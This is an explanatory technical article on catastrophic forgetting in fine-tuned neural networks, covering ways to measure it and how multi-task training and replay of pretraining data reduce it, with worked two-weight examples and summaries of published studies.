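# Multi-task learning as a remedy for forgetting, and what can replace the pretraining data when it is unavailable

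## What fine-tuning can erase, and how the loss is measured

A neural network trained further on a new task often gets worse at what it could do before. Multi-task learning, which means training one model on several tasks at once, prevents much of this forgetting when the old tasks are included with the new one. This requires the old data, which for language models is mostly a huge body of text that most developers don't share when they release a model. Anyone who adapts such a model needs a substitute for that text and a way to tell whether the substitute worked.

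The *source task* is what the model learned first, which for a language model is mostly predicting its original training text. The *target task* is the new one. *Forgetting* is a drop in performance on the source task caused by training on the target task.

### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Aljundi, 2019) describes it as a chain of simpler functions, called layers, each with its own weights and each applied to the output of the one before. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

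Training needs a number that goes down as the model improves. For language models this is the next-token loss, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

When the loss is computed with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. At a loss of 2.0 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.135 (e⁻²). At 2.1 nats, that probability is about 0.122.

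The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on target data, usually far less of it. In one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), by Marek, Cho and colleagues, a small model was pretrained on 30 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned on a set of 10 million tokens of mathematics, smaller by a factor of 3,000. Fine-tuning can use fixed example answers (supervised fine-tuning), or it can reward the model for good answers among those it produces (reinforcement learning).

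### Why training on the target alone does damage

A model with two weights, a and b, can show how fine-tuning erases what a model has learned. Its output for an input (x, y) is a·x + b·y. The source task is a single example with input (1, 0) and correct output 1. The model starts at a = 1, b = 0, so it gets this example right. The target task is also a single example, with input (1, 1) and correct output 3. The model initially outputs 1, which is too low by 2. Both weights affect this output equally, so gradient steps on the target task raise them by the same amount, and training ends at a = 2, b = 1, where the output is 3. The model's output on the source example is now 2 instead of 1.

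Yet a = 1, b = 2 would have got both examples right. Training did not find that solution because the loss did not include the source example.

The damage also starts slowly. Once each weight has moved by d, the squared error on the source example is d², so the first small steps raise the error very little and later ones raise it more. Pretraining leaves a language model in much the same position, with a small gradient on the source loss, and the harm depends on how far the weights then move in directions that raise that loss. But the rise can be abrupt. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change in the weights wrecks earlier learning.

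In 1989, ten years before French's review, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen ran the experiment that made the problem famous. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the "twos" sums. According to French, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials and to 1% after five more, and by 15 trials the network could not answer any of them correctly. By contrast, people who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic interference and attributed it to the single set of weights that all the sums shared, which also lets a network generalise from one example to another.

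Forgetting also occurs in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Marek and colleagues trained a transformer with 2 million weights on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as training on the next one began.

Large pretrained models seldom lose everything in this way. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the checkpoints they started from and found low to moderate forgetting in most of them. Partial losses are harder to notice than total ones, and some measures can miss them.

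### Loss on source text

The most direct way to measure forgetting is to compare the model's next-token loss on held-out pretraining text before and after fine-tuning. This takes little compute and detects small changes. Marek and colleagues also convert the loss into an equivalent percentage of the pretraining tokens, which is easier to interpret. A model at 90% after fine-tuning has the loss it would have had if pretrained on 10% fewer tokens.

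Because the loss averages over all tokens, it can hide the decline of a single skill. Suppose that one skill accounts for a thousandth of the text, and fine-tuning raises the loss on that thousandth by a full nat, which is a severe decline. The overall loss rises by only 0.001 nats, which nobody will notice. Measuring the loss separately on each kind of held-out text helps. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with an artificial grammar, where the split is exact. It tracks the prediction loss separately on strings built from rules that the fine-tuning data keeps and on strings built from rules that it drops. Natural text can't be divided so exactly, but separate figures for code, encyclopedia articles and each major language are easy to compute.

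After pretraining, developers usually train a chat model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests before they release it. Loss on web text is also a poor measure of whether those behaviors survive later fine-tuning.

The measure requires source text. Marek and colleagues could use this measure for the models they pretrained themselves on public corpora. For their experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model whose pretraining data is not public, they used average accuracy on three question-answering tests instead. A public corpus can replace the missing text for measurement, but the result then describes text similar to the source rather than the source itself.

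### Change in the model's predictions

A different approach asks only how much the model has changed. The usual yardstick is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the old model's probabilities and q for the new model's,

KL = Σ p log(p/q),

summed over all possible next tokens. If the old model gave three candidate tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.10 nats. Identical predictions give zero.

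Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on prior data, which is close to what this measure captures on source inputs. However, the measure counts every change, including improvements.

KL divergence measured on target inputs needs no source data, yet it can predict how much a model forgets on the source task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image classifier on two tasks, fine-tuned it on one (deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even), and measured its accuracy on the other (recognising items of clothing). Across training methods and settings, the KL divergence on the digit images predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing with an R² of 0.96, so a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. In fine-tuning runs on a language model with 3 billion weights, the R² was 0.71.

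That makes KL on target inputs a useful warning sign of forgetting during training, but a fit of 0.71 leaves much unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues tested prior abilities with six benchmarks but plot them on a single axis, so the fit does not show which ability is being lost. They also say that they cannot explain the mechanism and that the behaviour of the largest models is unknown.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the target prompts, which is the obvious way to act on this finding, and one model still lost 36% of its score on a document-reading test. The penalties were light, so the result does not refute the correlation, but it does show that adding a KL term to the loss does not guarantee that a model will keep its earlier abilities.

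### Distance moved by the weights

Weight distance is the easiest measure to compute because it needs the two sets of weights and no data, but it predicts forgetting poorly. In the image-classifier experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues got an R² of 0.34 when they predicted forgetting from the sum of absolute weight changes. Weighting the squared changes by Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the predictions depend on each weight, raised the R² to 0.58. However, they computed that estimate on source inputs, so this version needs source data.

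In the two-weight model, forgetting depends on the direction the weights move, so the distance they move is a misleading measure of it. Training moved the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 1), a distance of about 1.4, and broke the source answer. The solution that keeps both answers, (1, 2), is farther from the starting point, at a distance of 2.

Counting how many weights changed is no better. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's updates appeared sparse only because a low-precision number format rounded small changes away. At higher precision, the updates were no longer sparse, and performance stayed the same.

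People still use distance as a stand-in for the source loss, as the fine-tuning optimiser RecAdam does when there is no source data. In a similar two-task test by Kumar and colleagues, explicit penalties on distance left accuracy on the old task at about 18%, down from 88.7% before fine-tuning. Distance can be worth logging, but a small value is not evidence that the source abilities are intact.

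### Benchmark scores

Most studies of released models fall back on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks need no source data and test abilities that users care about. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard measure, which is the drop in accuracy from before training to after it, averaged over the tests outside the target task. Its suite includes two safety tests, because fine-tuning often erodes a model's safety behaviour even when the new data has nothing to do with safety, and few people fine-tuning for an unrelated task would think to check.

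Harmon and colleagues object even to a single benchmark score because it is an average, so remembering one president can offset forgetting another. They separately count items that go from right to wrong (forgetting) and items that go from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer. In their data, instruction tuning produced spikes of forgetting in culture and general knowledge alongside clear gains in mathematics.

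On multiple-choice tests some of these flips are luck. If a model picks at random whenever it lacks the answer, then with m options it gets one item right by chance for every m − 1 it gets wrong. The share of right-to-wrong flips to expect from luck alone is therefore

(1 − accuracy before)/(m − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 80% on a four-option test both before and after fine-tuning, even though 12% of the items flip from right to wrong, because another 12% flip from wrong to right. The formula estimates chance flips from right to wrong at 0.20/3 × 0.20, or about 1.3% of the items, which leaves 10.7% as real forgetting.

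The correction does not account for every change unrelated to training. Harmon and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, as is common, so an item that a model gets right four times in five can flip between right and wrong without any training. Running the unchanged model twice and counting the flips gives a baseline for the flips seen after training.

A model can also answer wrongly without having lost the knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues asked a model specialised for code a plain question about a US president, it could reply and then continue into code, with the answer somewhere in the output. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Early researchers faced the same ambiguity and measured how readily a network relearned the old material. French describes networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but recovered it after very little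 retraining, though later work found cases where the loss was deeper. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* similarly distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in the network's internal representations, and uses separate probes to measure the drift.

Users get the wrong answer whether fine-tuning has suppressed a behaviour or erased it, so the distinction makes little difference to someone about to deploy the model. It matters for repair, because suppressed behaviour may come back with a better prompt or a little retraining.

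### Averages over a suite, and the worst-k curve

Averaging across benchmarks repeats the problem on a larger scale, and here the losses can be very large. Kumar and colleagues, whose own remedy is to hold the model's predictions fixed on strings of random tokens, propose a simple replacement for the average. For each benchmark outside the target task, compute the relative change:

change = (score after − score before) / score before

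The worst-k value is the mean of the k worst changes across the benchmarks. At k = 1 it is the change on the worst benchmark, and when k equals the number of benchmarks it is the average change. The worst-k curve plots this value for every k.

The scores below are invented.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 80 | 56 | −30% |
| Reading documents | 70 | 63 | −10% |
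| Common sense | 60 | 63 | +5% |
| Science questions | 40 | 46 | +15% |
| Arithmetic | 50 | 60 | +20% |

The average change is zero, but the worst-k values for k = 1 to k = 5 are −30%, −20%, −11.7%, −5% and 0%. Reporting only the k = 5 value would make it seem that the model had forgotten nothing.

Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle both images and text, by reinforcement learning on one narrow domain at a time, then tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. After training on a navigation task, the 2-billion-weight model improved by 0.4% on average, but its score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell 40.5%, from 82.5 to 49.1. Gains in mathematics and general visual questions offset that loss in the average. A larger model trained on puzzles improved by 2.0% on average but lost 44.6% on its worst benchmark.

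The abstract quotes a drop of up to 67%, which is again on CountBenchQA and comes from a run of plain reinforcement learning, with no safeguard against forgetting, on questions about medical images. The abstract mentions this drop alongside flat averages, but the per-benchmark scores show that they came from different runs. In the 67% run, all ten benchmarks fell, by about 36% on average, so any measure would have shown the loss. Flat averages hid losses of around 40 to 45% in other runs. Of the 68 runs that learned their target task well enough to count, 20 lost more than 20% on at least one benchmark even though their average change was better than −5%.

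It is less clear how far this applies to text-only models. Kumar and colleagues tested four and found that they forgot far less with reinforcement learning. One image-and-text model, the 4-billion-weight version, also lost little when it learned navigation, with a worst drop of about 1%.

The curve also has weaknesses. Relative changes give extra weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. In the invented table, the average relative change is zero although the average score fell from 60 to 57.6. The worst of ten noisy results will also usually look like a decline even if nothing has changed, so a worst-1 value of a few per cent means little without a repeat run of the original model. Noise is unlikely to explain a 33-point fall on CountBenchQA, where the sampling error is around 4 points.

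The more serious limit is that the curve covers only the benchmarks in the suite. Kumar and colleagues tested one method that holds the model's predictions steady on a curated set of real images and text. After navigation training, the model's worst drop was 14.1% on the original ten benchmarks and 29.9% on six further ones. It could still read text in images, which the curated set covered, but got worse at answering questions about diagrams, which the set did not cover. Someone choosing a suite before fine-tuning should therefore include abilities that seem unrelated to the target task, and hold back a few benchmarks until the method and its settings are final.

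## Why training on old and new tasks together preserves the old ones

Fine-tuning broke the source answer in the two-weight model because the loss contained only the target example. Joint training puts the source task back into the loss. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, write this as

Loss = λ · Loss_T + (1 − λ) · Loss_S

where Loss_T is the loss on the target task, Loss_S is the loss on the source task, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. At λ = 1 this is ordinary fine-tuning.

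They argue that joint training avoids catastrophic forgetting because the source loss is "always part of the optimization objective". If a gradient step damages the source task, Loss_S rises, and the next gradient includes a term that pushes the weights back. Nobody has to work out which weights the old abilities depend on, or even list those abilities, because the source data supply that information through the gradient.

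Joint training doesn't guarantee that the source loss will stay where it was, because it can still make the model worse at the source task if that lowers the target loss by enough to make up for it.

In practice, replay, which older papers call rehearsal, mixes some source examples into the training batches to estimate the gradient of the loss over all the source data. The meaning of λ varies between papers. Marek and colleagues multiply the replay term by λ and leave the target term unweighted, so their λ = 10 corresponds to λ = 1/11 in the formula above. In their experiment with mathematical text, adding the next-token loss on real pretraining text at that setting prevented most of the forgetting that plain fine-tuning caused.

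### A worked example

Take a new model with two weights, a and b, and these losses:

source loss = ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

target loss = ½(a + b − 1)²

Pretraining has left the weights (a, b) at (0, 0), where the source loss is zero. Moving a to 1 would raise the source loss to 5, while moving b to 1 would raise it to only 0.05. The target loss is zero wherever a + b = 1, so every point on that line solves the target task perfectly, but some points raise the source loss far more than others.

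Fine-tuning alone leads to a bad solution. The target gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise together and stop at (0.5, 0.5), where the target loss is zero but the source loss is 1.26, nearly all of it due to *a*.

If we now train jointly with λ = ½ and a learning rate of 0.2, the first step takes both weights to 0.1. It goes in the same direction as in fine-tuning because the source gradient is zero at the starting point. The target gradient then pushes each weight up with magnitude 0.8, while the source gradient pushes a down with magnitude 1.0 and b down with magnitude only 0.01. The second step therefore lowers a to 0.08 and raises b to 0.179.

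Training ends where the two gradients cancel for each weight:

10a + (a + b − 1) = 0

0.1b + (a + b − 1) = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 10a = 0.1b, so b is 100 times a. The solution is a = 1/111 and b = 100/111, or about (0.009, 0.90). At this point the source loss is 0.041 and the target loss is 0.004. Joint training has changed mostly b, the direction in which the source loss is nearly flat.

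The balance between the two losses matters less than one might expect:

| λ | a | b | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fine-tuning alone) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.979 | 0.048 | 0.00006 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.901 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.524 | 0.014 | 0.111 |

The source loss never rises above 0.05 as λ approaches 1, but it jumps to 1.26 when λ is exactly 1. Even a tiny weight on the source loss leads training to the best point on the target line, if it runs long enough. With λ = 0.99, the weights reach the line quickly and then move along it about 40 times more slowly, so a short run would stop near (0.5, 0.5).

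A penalty on weight changes could reach a similar solution without replay, but only if it penalised changes in *a* much more heavily than changes in *b*. Joint training uses the source data to determine how much *a* and *b* each matter to the old task.

### From multi-task learning to rehearsal

Joint training began as a way to do better on a new task. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained a small network to steer a simulated vehicle from images of the road. He added eight extra outputs, such as the positions of the road's edges and centre, which shared one layer of the network with the steering output. The steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone, although both used the same images.

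In an earlier paper, Caruana attributed such gains to the way the tasks' gradients add together at the shared layer. The same addition protects the source task in the worked example.

Caruana also considered tasks that arrive one after another. He advised storing the training data and retraining on everything whenever a new task arrives. He suggested generating synthetic data from the earlier models if the data can't be stored, an idea that language-model researchers have since taken up. He preferred training in parallel partly because task order then doesn't matter, and partly because a later task can help an earlier one.

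Researchers studying catastrophic forgetting also came to much the same practice. Anthony Robins was already studying rehearsal as a remedy in 1993. This work grew into the field of continual learning, which studies models that learn a sequence of tasks. Rehearsal of stored examples remains one of the field's main methods.

An agent can lose an old skill when the data for it drops out of the training mix. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four kinds of simulated parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. The algorithm PPO, which discards its experience after each update, lost the first skill, perpendicular parking, soon after training switched to the second. SAC, which learns from a buffer of its last million steps, kept perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million,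 when new data had overwritten half of the data from that task.

PPO and SAC differ in more than the buffer, so running SAC with several buffer sizes would have been a cleaner test. Still, the timing is what we would expect from the joint-training argument. When Nolle and colleagues instead picked one of the four tasks at random for each episode, the agents did about as well on each task as agents trained on that task alone.

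### When one set of weights can serve both tasks

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, set out what a learner would have to do in order never to forget. Their ideal learner solves the first task and keeps every set of weights that solves it equally well. It then looks for solutions to the second task only among those, and continues in the same way:

K_t = the members of K_(t−1) that minimise L_t

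Here L_t is the loss on task t, K_t is the set of weight settings left after t tasks, and K_0 contains all possible settings. Nobody can run this procedure on a real network, because even one best setting is hard to find.

The procedure is useful as a standard of comparison. Suppose that at least one setting of the weights minimises every task's loss at once. Peng and colleagues prove that the ideal learner then never forgets, and that joint training finds exactly the same solutions:

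K_t = the weights that minimise α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_tL_t

for any positive numbers α. The reason is simple. A shared solution brings every term to its lowest possible value, so no other weights can make the sum smaller, and any weights that equal it on the sum must equal it on every term. The balance between the tasks makes no difference.

The earlier two-weight model, with one source example and one target example, meets this condition because a = 1, b = 2 gets both right. Joint training would find that solution at any λ strictly between 0 and 1. In the worked example above, however, λ affects the result because the source loss has its only minimum at (0, 0), which is wrong for the target. If the coefficient 0.1 were zero, (0, 1) would solve both tasks perfectly.

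A language model is probably closer to the worked example. Fine-tuning often trains the model to give different answers to inputs it could already handle, such as short replies where it used to give long ones. If the source data contain the same prompts with the old answers, no weights can fit both perfectly. Peng and colleagues suggest that approximately shared solutions might be enough for the equivalence, but they don't work out that case.

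When the tasks share no solution, the ideal learner can be worse than joint training, depending on what the user needs. Suppose the source task requires a + b = 1 and the target task requires a + b = 2. The ideal learner keeps only solutions to the source task, so it never learns the target task. Joint training with equal weights ends at a + b = 1.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on both tasks.

Someone who knows how much forgetting is tolerable can also minimise the target loss while keeping the source loss below a limit. In the worked example, a limit of 0.041 gives the same solution as λ = ½. The limit is easier to choose than λ because people measure forgetting in the same units. Peng and colleagues analyse a version of this constrained problem that allows some slack because the data is limited, and prove a separate guarantee for each task.

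For ordinary rehearsal, which trains on a stored sample of the old data, their guarantee covers only the sum of the losses. With high probability, the expected total loss exceeds the best possible total by no more than

error(new data) + Σ error(stored sample of each old task)

Each error term shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. A single task could account for all the excess error. The bound is the same for any random sample, which weakens the case for elaborate schemes for choosing which examples to keep. Peng and colleagues also cite evidence that such schemes don't necessarily beat random choice.

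The theorem bears on an old dispute about whether rehearsal merely makes a network memorise its few stored examples. A large enough sample prevents this in principle, but the bound is small only when the number of stored examples far exceeds n log n, where n is the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, n log n is about 20 billion, so anyone deciding how much text to replay has to rely on experiments.

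### Tasks that conflict

Papers on continual learning usually treat joint training as the best result any method could achieve. Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, found a setting where joint training was not the best. They trained image networks to give the same output for an image before and after a distortion, and counted each kind of distortion as a task. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the five tasks were cropping, flipping, changing the colours, adding noise and converting to grey. They then froze the network and measured how well a simple classifier could recognise the objects from the network's output.

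Joint training on all five tasks gave 50.6% accuracy, less than the 53.6% from cropping alone. Learning the tasks one at a time gave between 52.2% and 60.9%, depending on the order. The sequential network was partly protected against forgetting because it had to retain enough information to predict the outputs of a frozen copy of its earlier self.

Most of the harm came from the conversion to grey. Joint training on the other four distortions reached 59.6%, and adding this task lowered that by nine points, presumably because a network that learns to ignore colour loses something useful for recognising objects. With the tasks in the same order, the sequential learner lost only half a point at that step.

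The result is weaker evidence against joint training as a remedy for forgetting than the title suggests. Wu and colleagues scored the networks on object recognition, which neither method trained on directly. Joint training may have done well on its own loss, which included a task that hurt the final score. Someone trying to preserve a language model's source performance includes that performance in the loss. The experiment is a better argument against replaying all the old data, since some of it may work against the abilities the user wants.

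Caruana had seen something similar with hospital data, where adding an extra output made his network worse at ranking high-risk pneumonia patients. He recommended testing multi-task learning on each new problem.

In *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) question the timing of rehearsal. The usual method, which they call concurrent rehearsal, trains on new and stored data together. Their alternative, sequential rehearsal, trains on the new task first and then on the stored data from each old task in turn, so it still needs old data.

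They compare the two methods mathematically in linear models with more weights than training examples, where many solutions fit the data exactly and training goes to the nearest one. With two tasks, forgetting has the form

forgetting = c₁ · ‖w₁‖² + c₂ · ‖w₁ − w₂‖² + noise terms

where w₁ and w₂ are the true weights for the old and new tasks, so ‖w₁ − w₂‖² measures how different the tasks are. Concurrent rehearsal has the smaller c₁ and sequential rehearsal has the smaller c₂. Concurrent rehearsal therefore forgets less when the tasks are similar and the data have little noise, and sequential rehearsal forgets less when the tasks are very different.

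A small case suggests why. A model with weights (a, b) starts at (0, 0), with one new example that requires a + b = 1 and one stored example that requires a + 1.1b = 2. The inputs are nearly the same, but the answers are far apart. The only weights that fit both are (−9, 10), which would give extreme answers to most other inputs. Sequential rehearsal first moves to (0.5, 0.5) to fit the new example, then to about (0.93, 0.97) to fit the stored one. These weights stay close to the start, but the new example now gives 1.9 instead of 1.

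Deng and colleagues also tested a hybrid on image networks. It rehearses most old tasks alongside the new one and the least similar old task afterwards, with similarity measured by how well the tasks' gradients align. On five tasks drawn from TinyImageNet, the hybrid raised final accuracy from 61.1% to 63.3% and cut forgetting from 13.3 points to 9.6. With 20 tasks, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.5%.

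The largest reduction in forgetting came in a test that corrupted the images of one TinyImageNet task to make it more different from the others. Forgetting fell from 15.2 points with concurrent rehearsal to 1.9 with the hybrid, but final accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 55.1%. These figures imply that average accuracy on a task just after learning it was 64.9% with concurrent rehearsal and 56.6% with the hybrid, so much of the reduction in forgetting came from the hybrid learning the tasks less well at first.

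The theory also assumes that the model has not trained on the stored examples before, and the networks started from random weights. It is unclear how much carries over to a pretrained language model. When source data is available, concurrent rehearsal remains the sensible default, and a short final phase on source data is worth trying if the two tasks clearly conflict. The target score needs checking after that phase, because the model no longer trains on the target task last.

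### Models with no room left

Joint training also needs a model with enough capacity for both tasks. Caruana noticed that multi-task networks often did worse when their shared layer was much smaller than the combined layers of good single-task networks. In the linear models that Deng and colleagues studied, forgetting approaches zero as the number of weights grows without limit.

Marek and colleagues looked for this limit in language models. They trained a small transformer on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, and it didn't reach a low loss on both languages with any mixture. No choice of λ would help such a model, because even training on both languages from the start doesn't produce weights that are good at both.

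They then compared two models with 6 million weights each. One had trained on about 120 million tokens (20 per weight) and the other on about 100 billion (17,000 per weight). They fine-tuned both on Spanish. To protect the models' English, they replaced the source loss with a KL penalty on text that the original model had generated.

The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. The strength of the penalty determined the tradeoff between the two languages.

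Marek and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider set of runs. They trained each model until it reached a fixed loss on Spanish, and counted it as a failure if it hadn't within 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached that loss, but with severe forgetting. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small or heavily trained models never reached the required loss.

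Their explanation is that the heavily trained models had no spare capacity. By earlier estimates, a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is only 1.5 to 3 megabytes for 6 million weights. Long pretraining might also make a model harder to fine-tune for other reasons, so the comparison across training lengths doesn't show that capacity is the cause. But among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, which supports the capacity explanation.

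This could matter for small released models. Pretraining uses its budget most efficiently at about 7 to 20 tokens per weight, but developers often train small models for much longer to make them cheap to run, sometimes on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. That is well beyond what the heavily trained model in this experiment received.

It is unclear how far the limit applies to models of practical size. Most of the models Marek and colleagues trained had no more than 46 million weights, and they inferred spare capacity from size and pretraining loss without measuring it. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may also require far less new information than learning Spanish. In their experiments with mathematical text, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did, so replay is the first thing to try. If every setting strong enough to protect the source task also stops the model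 from learning the target, the model may lack capacity, and a larger one is worth trying.

### When only the target matters

Chen and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a person fine-tuning a model may care only about the target task, while joint training does not minimise the loss on that task alone. In the worked example, equal weighting leaves a target loss of 0.004, while fine-tuning alone reaches zero. Caruana similarly held that if only one task matters, it is usually best to optimise for that task and let the others get worse.

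Chen and colleagues respond by changing the balance during training:

λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the number of steps so far, t₀ is the step at which the two losses have equal weight, and k controls how abrupt the change is. The source loss has most of the weight early in training, and the target loss has almost all of it by the end. If k is very large, the schedule becomes source training followed by ordinary fine-tuning. If k is close to zero, λ stays near ½ and the schedule becomes joint training.

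In the worked example, dropping the source loss at the end of joint training preserves most of the benefit. Suppose joint training has reached (0.009, 0.90) when the source loss is dropped. The target gradient raises both weights by the same small amount, to about (0.054, 0.946), where the target loss is zero and training stops. The source loss is then 0.059, compared with 1.26 for fine-tuning from the start. Gradient descent goes to the nearest target solution, and joint training has already moved the weights close to one with low source loss.

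On real target data, the target loss rarely reaches zero, so its gradient keeps moving the weights after the schedule has phased out the source loss, and forgetting can resume. Chen and colleagues tested their schedule on BERT, an early language model, and found that a slower shift left the weights closer to their pretrained values but took longer to learn the target. They used a weight penalty in place of the source loss and measured forgetting only by how far the weights moved from their pretrained values, so their experiment doesn't show how well the schedule preserves source performance.

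The objection is also weaker for a general-purpose language model than for Caruana's networks. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on questions about its products may measure only the accuracy of the answers, yet its customers need the model to cope with misspelt questions and refuse dangerous requests. If the target data don't require those abilities, the target score won't reflect a decline in them.

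Old data can help with the target task too. Marek and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang, who found that replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning let models learn more from the same amount of target data.

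## How much pretraining data to mix in when it is available

Someone who has the original pretraining text can turn fine-tuning into joint training by drawing each example from the source data with probability p and from the target data otherwise. On average, the model then trains on the joint loss from before, with λ = 1 − p. The replay fraction p is both the source task's weight in that loss and its average share of the training examples. With p = 1%, a run of 10,000 examples includes about 100 from the source.

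In the worked example with two weights, training slowly reached the right solution even with a source weight of 1%. How small p can be in practice depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, because both affect how far the weights move.

### Learning rate and stopping point

A low learning rate reduces forgetting but makes training take longer. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at various learning rates until all reached the same Spanish loss. The models trained at lower rates forgot less, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further.

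Replay, which mixed source and target text in each batch, let a model train at a high learning rate, reach the required Spanish loss much sooner and still keep most of its English. Replay adds text to process, but it can reduce total training time by making a low learning rate unnecessary.

Finetuning usually stops where the loss on held-out target data is lowest. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a small target set, this loss falls and then rises again as the model memorises the examples, while the source loss climbs throughout. Training past the minimum therefore makes the model worse at both tasks. Stopping earlier sacrifices some target performance to preserve more source performance.

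### Early uses of a small share

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, started from T0, a model already trained on 50 language datasets written as instructions. They taught it new tasks, such as simplifying text and writing haiku, while rehearsing 0%, 0.25% or 1% of the data for each old task. Without rehearsal, the model's scores on 12 other datasets fell sharply. With 0.25% they were almost stable, and with 1% they did not change, although the rehearsal data included nothing from those 12. After learning eight new tasks in sequence with 1% rehearsal, the 11-billion-parameter version kept 99.8% of the performance it could reach by training on each task separately.

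In Scialom and colleagues' experiment, 1% replay means that old examples make up a third of the training data, so p is about 33%. The 1% is a percentage of each old task's data, which they counted as 100,000 examples. Replay therefore adds 1,000 examples from each of 50 tasks, or 50,000 in all, to the new task's 100,000. The 0.25% setting gives a p of about 11%. People sometimes cite this result as evidence that 1% replay is enough, but it doesn't show that a p of 1% is enough.

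OpenAI used source text in the same year to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the objective for its reinforcement learning stage, which training maximises:

average of [reward − β · log(π_new / π_old)] + γ · average of log π_new(pretraining text)

π_new is the probability the current model assigns to a text, and π_old is the probability the model assigned before reinforcement learning. The first average is over the model's own answers to customers' prompts, and its β term discourages answers that were unlikely under the old model. The γ term is the negative of the next-token loss on pretraining text, summed over tokens instead of averaged, so γ sets the weight on the source task.

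Ouyang and colleagues added the γ term because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks, even with the β term in place. Raters liked the model's answers about as much with the pretraining text as without it, as one would hope from replay. Ratings of answers to customers' prompts would therefore not have revealed the drop in benchmark scores.

In their 2024 paper, *Simple and scalable strategies to continually pre-train large language models*, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues applied replay to continual pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on a large new body of text. Bethune and colleagues credit the paper with observing that mixing in a small percentage of the old data reduces forgetting in this setting too.

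### A law for forgetting

Bethune and colleagues wanted to predict how much a model forgets at a given p. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on RedPajama V2, a public collection of web text. They then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text from another public collection, The Pile, including scientific papers, emails, program code and court opinions. Across the 1,500 runs, the target sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and p was 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%.

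Each run lasted 12,000 steps at a constant learning rate, one thirtieth of the highest rate in pretraining. Bethune and colleagues took the checkpoint with the lowest held-out target loss and measured its loss on held-out source text. This formula fits the results:

source loss after = source loss before + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

D is the number of target tokens and N is the number of weights. The constants A, B, E, α and β are positive and differ between kinds of text. Forgetting falls as N grows. It rises with D because a larger target set takes more steps to learn, so the weights drift further.

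Replay enters the formula only by multiplying the model size N, so a model fine-tuned with replay forgets as much as a model 1 + B·p times larger would without it. Bethune and colleagues interpret this as a fraction of the weights staying assigned to the source task, where they are B times more efficient. They base this interpretation on the fitted curve and did not examine the models' internals to check it.

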